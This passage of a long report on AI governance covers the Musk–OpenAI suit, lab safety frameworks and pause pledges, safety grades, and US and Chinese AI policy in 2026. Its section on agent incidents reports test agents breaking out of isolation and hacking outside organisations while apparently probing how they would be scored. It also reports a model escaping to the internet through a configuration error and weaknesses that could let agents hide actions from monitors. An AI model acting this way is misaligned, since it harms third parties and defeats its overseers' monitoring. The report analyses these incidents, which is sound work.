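Musk's lawsuit could have reversed much of this. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had given $38 million into a business for their own benefit. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

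On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he had understood what was happening only in 2023, but the jurors decided that any harm to him had occurred too long before he sued.

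The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (The Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Musk said he would appeal. He was poorly placed to defend the original plan, since he owned a competing AI company and had asked for majority ownership of OpenAI in 2017.

### Does the nonprofit still have control?

The Foundation has kept its formal powers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and could still dismiss Altman by replacing the company's directors. But Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) called a repeat of his November 2023 firing extremely unlikely because he now had much tighter control over the nonprofit's board. This journalist's judgement predates the final terms of the restructuring, but D'Angelo was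 the only director who had voted against Altman and was still on the board.

A tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), shows that the Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of that year, it held OpenAI shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation. The directors would therefore probably reduce the value of the charity they run if they held back an important model or started another fight with the chief executive.

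Selling shares to the public would give OpenAI many more owners who expect a profit. The company filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026), but then postponed it. In November Brockman said the company would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027*, 2026).

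### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Hassabis and his co-founders had the opposite problem. Google owned DeepMind and gave it plenty of money, but the founders wanted Google to give up some of its control. When they sold the company in 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics board but never publicly named its members. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

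Google ended the talks that spring. It had little reason to agree, since it had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and had recently written off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt to it. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. He gained many more researchers and computers but became more firmly part of Google.

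So the man OpenAI's founders feared would become a dictator had spent years asking for limits on his own employer's power. Neither laboratory got the structure it wanted, but OpenAI's nonprofit kept its legal control, partly because public officials had a duty to protect a charity's assets. Nobody outside Google had a similar duty towards DeepMind, which was an ordinary subsidiary.

### Did money and staff defeat the plan, or did Altman?

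One reading is that OpenAI's founders had a sincere plan, which failed because they needed money and talented people. The other is that a small group lost control to a more skilful one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the trial had exposed the flaws and "outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires steering the technology.

The emails fit the first reading better, at least up to 2018. Sutskever and Brockman raised their fear of a dictatorship in private, at the risk of losing their largest donor, which suggests they meant it. They were also discussing a for-profit company in July 2017, well before Altman became chief executive, because they thought they couldn't build AGI without one. Any successor to Altman would also have needed billions of dollars.

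Altman's skill matters more in explaining why he was the one who won. In 2015 he thought the head of the research team probably shouldn't be on the board, but by 2019 he was both chief executive and a director. In 2023 he had the loyalty of most of the staff and, within three days, a job offer from Microsoft, while Shear had neither. But his skill had limits. He could not have made 700 people sign a letter, and in 2025 two state officials stopped him from removing the nonprofit's control.

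Nothing in the emails suggests that Altman intended from the start to take control of AGI, and Sutskever's memo is an accusation by an opponent. The documents show that the founders put much effort into choosing the board and very little into planning how it would prevail in a dispute with OpenAI's funders and employees. The Foundation, now run by their successors, has more money than any other American charity, but in such a dispute it would still need most of OpenAI's researchers to stay.

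## AI companies' safety pledges and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's founders trusted a board to know when to hold back. Since 2023, several AI companies have published rules, usually called safety frameworks, about which dangers would make them stop. Some included a pledge to pause, but each company judged for itself whether it was keeping its promise, as with OpenAI's Charter.

### How a safety framework is meant to work

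Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when most AI models could only chat and many of the dangers the company worried about did not exist yet. As Anthropic (2026) later explained in a blog post, the idea is that the company names a danger level, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and tests whether its models have reached it. If a model has, the company must have certain safeguards ready, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. Otherwise, the work has to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic had promised to pause both development and deployment in that case.

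The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025, the company switched on its third level of safeguards, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says having to comply pushed it to build better filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version of Anthropic's policy. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring large developers to publish such a framework.

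Anthropic left the higher safety levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would reach them. This was understandable given Collingridge's dilemma, since nobody could have specified the right safeguards in 2023. But as a result, the promise to pause was clearest for the levels that were easiest to meet.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic loosened some of its rules before it gave up the pledge. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It also doubled the time allowed between full assessments, from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it decided that security at this level did not have to stop sophisticated thieves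 on its own staff. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, the three-month schedule had left its teams too little time to improve their tests.

The large change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic said it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause or delay, even when a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards, according to the news site Firstpost. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while the others carried on, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely.

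Anthropic also had trouble applying its if-then rule, because it couldn't tell from its tests whether the "if" had happened. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and better models are available by the time such studies finish.

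Some of the higher safeguards may also be beyond any company's abilities. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national-security agencies.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The promises apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

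| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| It has a close rival with weak safety measures | Nothing about delay |

Anthropic lists the first two cases but omits the third, which is close to the situation in Hobbhahn's scenario. The pledge is therefore weakest in a close race.

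*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic's argument that one careful company cannot hold back the rest deserves a better answer than that. Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret failed because one careful physicist could not hold back the others. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it knew then that it probably couldn't provide the highest levels of protection alone. It hoped that governments would see the danger and act by the time it got that far. When they didn't, it had no other plan and dropped the pledge.

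A conditional promise can still matter. If every company promised to stop whenever the others did, they could all stop together, but they could also all carry on without breaking their word. To move from carrying on to stopping, they would need a way to check on each other and someone to go first. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades, though not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within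 each area, then averaged the area grades.

The table combines these grades with the December 2025 grades that the Future of Life Institute published for eight companies. Scores range from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
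| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

The small grade changes mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, and one passage in the July edition still gives it a C+. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

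"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own systems, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Companies have scored poorly in this area in all three recent editions. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that six reviewers graded seven companies for the July 2025 edition. No company got more than a D for existential safety, and Future of Life Institute quotes a reviewer as saying that "none of the companies has anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI under control. In the December edition, the top three companies got a D and the other five an F. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the reviewers again found no robust strategy for controlling systems smarter than people.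 The July 2026 edition lists D+ as the highest grade in this area, but its text gives the highest as C-.

The July 2026 reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group. It is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind except the top executives could halt a release.

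Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the objection that the panel leans towards concern. The institute has long called for strong action on AI, and several reviewers share its worries. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, has sat on all three panels. He wants companies to meet the standard he cites for nuclear reactors by showing that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, which no company could do for a long time.

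This is a good reason to distrust how low the grades are, but less reason to distrust the ranking, since the same people graded everyone. The objection doesn't affect the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing Anthropic's old and new policies. The ranking has another weakness, because companies score higher on the index for publishing things, and Hardin concedes that voluntary disclosure is much less common in Chinese business.

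The grades can even be too generous. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- between December and July, although the company dropped its pause pledge during that time. The reviewers severely criticised this retreat but also thought Anthropic had the most detailed framework, so a company can apparently raise its grade by adding detail even as it weakens its commitments.

Mistral, a French company that got the lowest score, had a different complaint: it told Axios that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral lets customers download its models and add their own safety controls, so it is defending its business. But it is also raising the concern that a small elite will plan AI's future, and a framework that keeps the best models in a few hands does nothing to address that concern.

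### What the agents did

Safety frameworks rely on companies to discover dangers by testing for them. In 2026, some of the harm came from the tests themselves, which involved agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

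At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest of these tests took place in April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

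Nobody at either company had wanted this, and the agents do not seem to have been trying to take over anything. Their behavior fits one of Hobbhahn's assumptions, that useful systems would sometimes pursue goals slightly different from the intended ones. But some 500 of OpenAI's agents did not take part in the attack, so a company's agents may not all act alike. That complicates the practice of counting all copies of a model as a single conspirator in a coup.

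### Stopping and starting again

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all work on its research computers in which its best models ran code or used tools that could reach the internet. It then let some of this work resume under tighter limits. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached "Critical", its own framework's level for extremely dangerous hacking ability.

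OpenAI next paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing for release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that this pause lasted two weeks, while OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

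| Date in 2026 | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week pause |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts its largest planned training run |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its own pauses |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra, without its full hacking abilities |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gets onto the internet, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
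| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed |

The September pause was the broadest of these. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it restarted 11 days after the pause began, which fits other reports that give the date as 20 September.

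During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to move between computers and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its best models without internet access. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's own agents did the search and OpenAI reported the result.

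On 22 October, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also described weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired everything that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the pauses brought significant costs and delays to its research, and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Staff have 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alert is a false alarm, and if they can't tell, they are supposed to stop the work. This rule looks much more like a workable pause pledge than anything based on danger levels, because it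 specifies who must act and how quickly. But it applies to a single alert and doesn't set out when the company should stop building more capable models.

### What company heads said about slowing down

In June, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached many conditions, requiring several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. None of the three offered to pause first, and none defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a similar impasse in 1946, when each wanted the other to take the first risk.

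OpenAI then paused in August and September without meeting any of these conditions. A company seems able to stop by itself when its own systems and reputation are at risk, even though it says it needs an international agreement to stop for the safety of others.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies first let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate with each other on how fast to go, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match this commitment, while Musk wrote "Dario is right." A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model,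 Muse, over safety concerns.

Outside evaluators could make a real difference, since they might see whether a company keeps its own rules. But the replies were easy to give, because Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace only in general terms, and the only step anyone committed to does not by itself slow AI development.

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further than Zuckerberg had. He wrote in a long post that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes much of it. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, or of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He criticised the belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe, which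 he called lazy thinking. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path" and avoid a "handover" of society to AI.

His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, the mathematician Levent Alpoge announced on 20 November that he had found a proof with Anthropic's Claude, and independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than this, so AI should soon automate it. He thought AI still lacked only know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. But a proof can be checked without physical changes such as rebuilding a factory, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the things Wang listed to take decades.

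Wang did not say whether Meta was on the default path. In a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said the path was not inevitable and that leaders mattered more than ever. He cited the delay to Muse and Meta's part in a voluntary White House safety accord as evidence that the company took safety seriously. He added that Zuckerberg wanted every AI company to use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of making AI that improves itself. The proposal is definite, although it also suits a company with billions of users, and Wang did not give a figure for "most" or explain how anyone could check.

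### A date for the machine but not for what follows

AI companies' most precise plans are about capability. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This plan has a deadline, intermediate steps and a way of measuring progress.

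Plans for what comes afterwards are much vaguer. Anthropic's public goals, which are among the more detailed, include ambitious research on security, complete records of its own AI development, and proposals for laws that grow stricter as the risks increase. But Anthropic calls these goals, not commitments. It also says it can't by itself guarantee that its systems will be safe once AI can do the work of large research teams. The goals are mostly about keeping AI under control, and include little about who would decide what to do with it or what would happen to the researchers it replaced.

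The contrast is slightly unfair because an engineering project is easier to schedule than a change in society. The Manhattan Project, too, was much better planned than the control of the bomb. A company that published a detailed plan for the world after superintelligence would also alarm people, who would reasonably ask what gave it the right. Company heads may therefore have thought about the matter without publishing a plan, but without one the public has nothing to examine or object to before March 2028.

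### Improvised, but also effective

The pauses look improvised. OpenAI's framework required it to take Astra's hacking abilities seriously, and it restricted those abilities before releasing the model, so the framework had some effect. But an accident stopped training in September, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring and cut off internet access only after its agents had escaped. It has not published any rule, set in advance, for how long to stop or what conditions to meet before restarting. People who expect chaos would predict this, and it resembles Lindblom's "muddling through."

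The pauses are also evidence against the strongest form of the chaos view, in which nobody can stop the race. OpenAI halted its most important work while trying to raise a great deal of money, although no law forced it to, and it did not need its rivals to agree. A small number of people evidently have the power to order such a pause. The public does not know exactly who they are, because the announcements came from the company as a whole.

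These pauses do not show that AI companies could stop for as long as they liked. The two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days altogether. If OpenAI's closest rival had been six months behind, as in Hobbhahn's scenario, they would have used up about 14% of OpenAI's lead. A one-year pause would have been twice as long as the lead. Both pauses were also for flaws that engineers could find and fix. A pause to solve the alignment of superintelligence would have no foreseeable end, and staff and investors might be much less patient.

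Both readings can therefore be right. A few people could stop the work, but they had not decided in advance when to do so, and they did not have to answer to anyone outside the company when they restarted it. OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for 22 days, twice the length of the pause, when it announced that the pause was over.

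## What Washington and Beijing have planned

OpenAI did not need any government's permission to restart training in October 2026. The American and Chinese governments are best placed to change that, because most of the leading AI companies are in their countries, and both have published many plans for AI. American officials mostly want to stay ahead of China, while Chinese officials mostly want AI used in every part of the economy. Neither government has published a plan for what to do if AI becomes far better than people at nearly everything.

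### Believing in AGI without a plan for it

Ben Buchanan advised President Biden's White House on AI. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade, and he has been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take this seriously. In March 2025, he discussed it with the journalist Ezra Klein, who also thought AGI was close. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus replied that Klein was much too certain, but agreed that AGI will matter a lot when it comes.

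Collingridge thought officials act too late because they don't know early enough what a technology will do. Buchanan held office while he could still have acted early, and he believed he knew roughly what was coming. But an official can believe this and still not know what to do, as the title of the Understanding AI article suggests.

The Biden administration's clearest goal was to stay ahead. In September 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month, the government stopped American companies from selling their best AI chips to China.

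Its approach to American developers was gentler. In July and September 2023, it obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies. That October, Biden signed an executive order that mostly gave instructions to government agencies, but it also led to a rule requiring developers to tell the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

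### A race with no finishing line

In July 2025, the Trump White House published its own plan, *America's AI Action Plan*. In the foreword, Trump gives the goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan itself opens by saying that America is in a race for dominance and must win it, as it won the space race. Asia Times counts more than 90 proposed government actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

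In the space race, President Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him back by the end of the 1960s, and everyone could see when NASA had done it. Dominance in AI has no such end point, because a country has to stay ahead every year. It is also only a position relative to other countries, so it leaves open who in the United States would control the AI, or how people would live if it did most of their work.

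The Action Plan's proposals were mostly instructions for federal agencies. Many aimed to remove rules, and none bound any company. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), argued that American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. A president can't repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. States kept passing AI laws, including one in Illinois that requires safety audits.

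### Thirty days to look at a model

By then, some AI models had become very good at hacking, and the administration wanted to see them before release. It prepared an order in May 2026 and invited the heads of the top AI companies to watch Trump sign it. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House then abruptly postponed the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

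One of the few changes was to how long the government could examine a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allowed up to 30. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a secret test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough for the government to examine, but developers can choose whether to take part. The order also bars using this process to create a licence or any other required permission to release a model. If an official finds that a model could shut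 down a power grid, he can tell the developer, but the order gives him no new power to stop the release.

The government and the developer also choose together which trusted partners get early access. This is sensible for hacking tools, since banks and hospitals need time to repair their systems. Davidson and colleagues recommended something similar to reduce the risk of a coup. But this arrangement also lets a few officials and executives decide, mostly in private, who gets the strongest models first.

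| US measure | What it requires of officials | What it requires of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 (revoked in 2025) | Write standards and assess risks | Report on their largest models |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Little until agencies act on it | Nothing |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Test hacking ability and set up voluntary reviews | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing | Nothing by law, but signatories promise controls and audits |
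| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Report to Trump within 120 days | Nothing yet |

The firmest federal rules restrict what American companies may sell to China. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence was the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. The Commerce Department had just extended its rules to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. So Washington has been much more willing to slow Chinese developers than American ones.

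### A page of promises

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of protection. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

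Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its drafters say only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose its own auditor, who may use a different test from its closest rival's auditor. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but this carries a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development.

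The accord mainly addresses accidents. Its signatories want controls to ensure that "their technology behaves as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But an AI system that was secretly loyal to a company's chief executive would be behaving as he intended. An independent auditor might discover the loyalty if the company let the auditor look for it, but the accord does not specifically call for this.

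CNA (2026) reports that members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team, an outside auditor and a public process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for its board committee to have met to review compliance. A company could therefore adopt its standards and have its directors review compliance with them on the same day.

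These dates are still an improvement on a general promise to be careful, because outsiders will be able to ask each company in January whom it hired. But there is no stated penalty for missing a date, and the companies have not agreed on what they would have to do after a bad audit.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October. He wants it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and that the technology improves the lives of all Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

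*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days from then to report, so its report is due on about 12 February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers to study risks to computer security and infrastructure, risks from biology and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and risks in "model control and accountability". It did not discuss any new laws at the meeting.

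The charter is more ambitious than the meeting was. Hindustan Times reports that the task force will examine civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It may also recommend that AI companies be legally required to report hacking and security breaches. Such a requirement would free the government from relying on companies to volunteer this information.

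Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Clayton cited the case on television as a reason to consider compulsory reporting. He rejected the excuse that an agent had acted by itself, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026).

Other departments have more definite aims. In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions involving AI and protect the American lead. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will also advise on laws that promote AI without "burdensome regulation". The Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, whose head wants "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence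 Office*.

If a small group is planning the arrival of transformative AI in the United States, its members probably signed the accord. The signers had as much power over AI as any group in the country, and together they produced a page about monitoring and auditing. They may have other, unpublished plans, but the changes of direction since May make it hard to believe that the administration is quietly carrying out a detailed plan.

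### China's dated targets

In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published the country's best-known AI plan, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, with targets for three dates.

| Target date | Position in AI | Size of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan |
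| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

The last column implies growth of about 21% a year between 2020 and 2030. The plan also set dates for writing ethical rules and laws on AI, rather than leaving regulation until the race was over.

Central planners in Beijing set the direction for such a plan but leave most of the work to local governments and companies, which compete for money and approval by following it. Local officials may therefore build things that look good in a report, even if no one needs them.

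In August 2025, the State Council added a policy called "AI Plus", which mainly promotes the use of AI. The policy's targets are for AI agents and devices with built-in AI to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in areas from factories to public services, and for China to have an "intelligent society" by 2035. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan continue this policy and call for extraordinary measures to make breakthroughs in chips and other technologies that China still imports.

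The American goal is to have the most powerful AI, while China's AI Plus plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this spread is the slow and difficult part, China has planned for the part that matters most. But if AI soon begins improving itself in a loop, as the AI Futures Project predicts, the country with the best laboratories could win before wide use of AI made much difference. The two countries' plans differ only in emphasis, since China's government is also paying for chips and research, and the American government wants its agencies to use AI.

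Officials trying to meet a 90% target could also count someone who never opens the AI assistant on his phone, much as a Soviet factory could meet its target with goods nobody wanted. The "intelligent society" planned for 2035 is nearly as vague a goal as American dominance. Even if China meets every target honestly, the plan leaves open what most people would do in such a society and how the Party would keep control of machines more capable than its own officials.

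China regulates its developers more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must first pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But these rules mostly cover what an AI system tells people, and they do much less to stop a company from training a dangerous model for its own use.

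### Was DeepSeek part of the plan?

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the American export ban of October 2022. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many Americans nonetheless took it as proof that China's planning had worked.

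In 2017, China's science ministry chose Baidu to lead in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. DeepSeek, which was not among them, is evidence that officials cannot identify in advance who will make the next breakthrough.

A defender of the plan could reply that the planners never claimed to know this. They wanted China to have many AI researchers and companies, and DeepSeek hired much of its staff from Chinese universities that the state had spent decades building up. DeepSeek's success also fits the 2025 target quite well. On this view, the Chinese state, like ARPANET's sponsors, paid for useful conditions and let other people produce results it hadn't foreseen.

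This reply is partly right, but a defender can use it to credit the state with any Chinese success, which makes the plan hard to fault. A fairer test is whether DeepSeek would have existed without the 2017 plan. The universities and the hedge fund, High-Flyer, existed before it. High-Flyer's chips were American, and Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The plan may have made recruiting easier, but it doesn't seem to have been essential.

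DeepSeek's timing may have depended on one rich man, Liang Wenfeng, taking an interest in AI. China's position probably didn't, since Alibaba, Z.ai and others were also building strong models. The state quickly embraced DeepSeek. Liang attended a meeting with China's premier on the day R1 came out, and another between Xi Jinping and business leaders in February, once the model was famous. A government can add a company to its plan after the company has succeeded, which makes the plan look better than it was.

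DeepSeek also complicates Washington's plan. The chip ban probably held China back, as intended, but it also gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to get more out of limited computing power. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

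### A telephone without a list of emergencies

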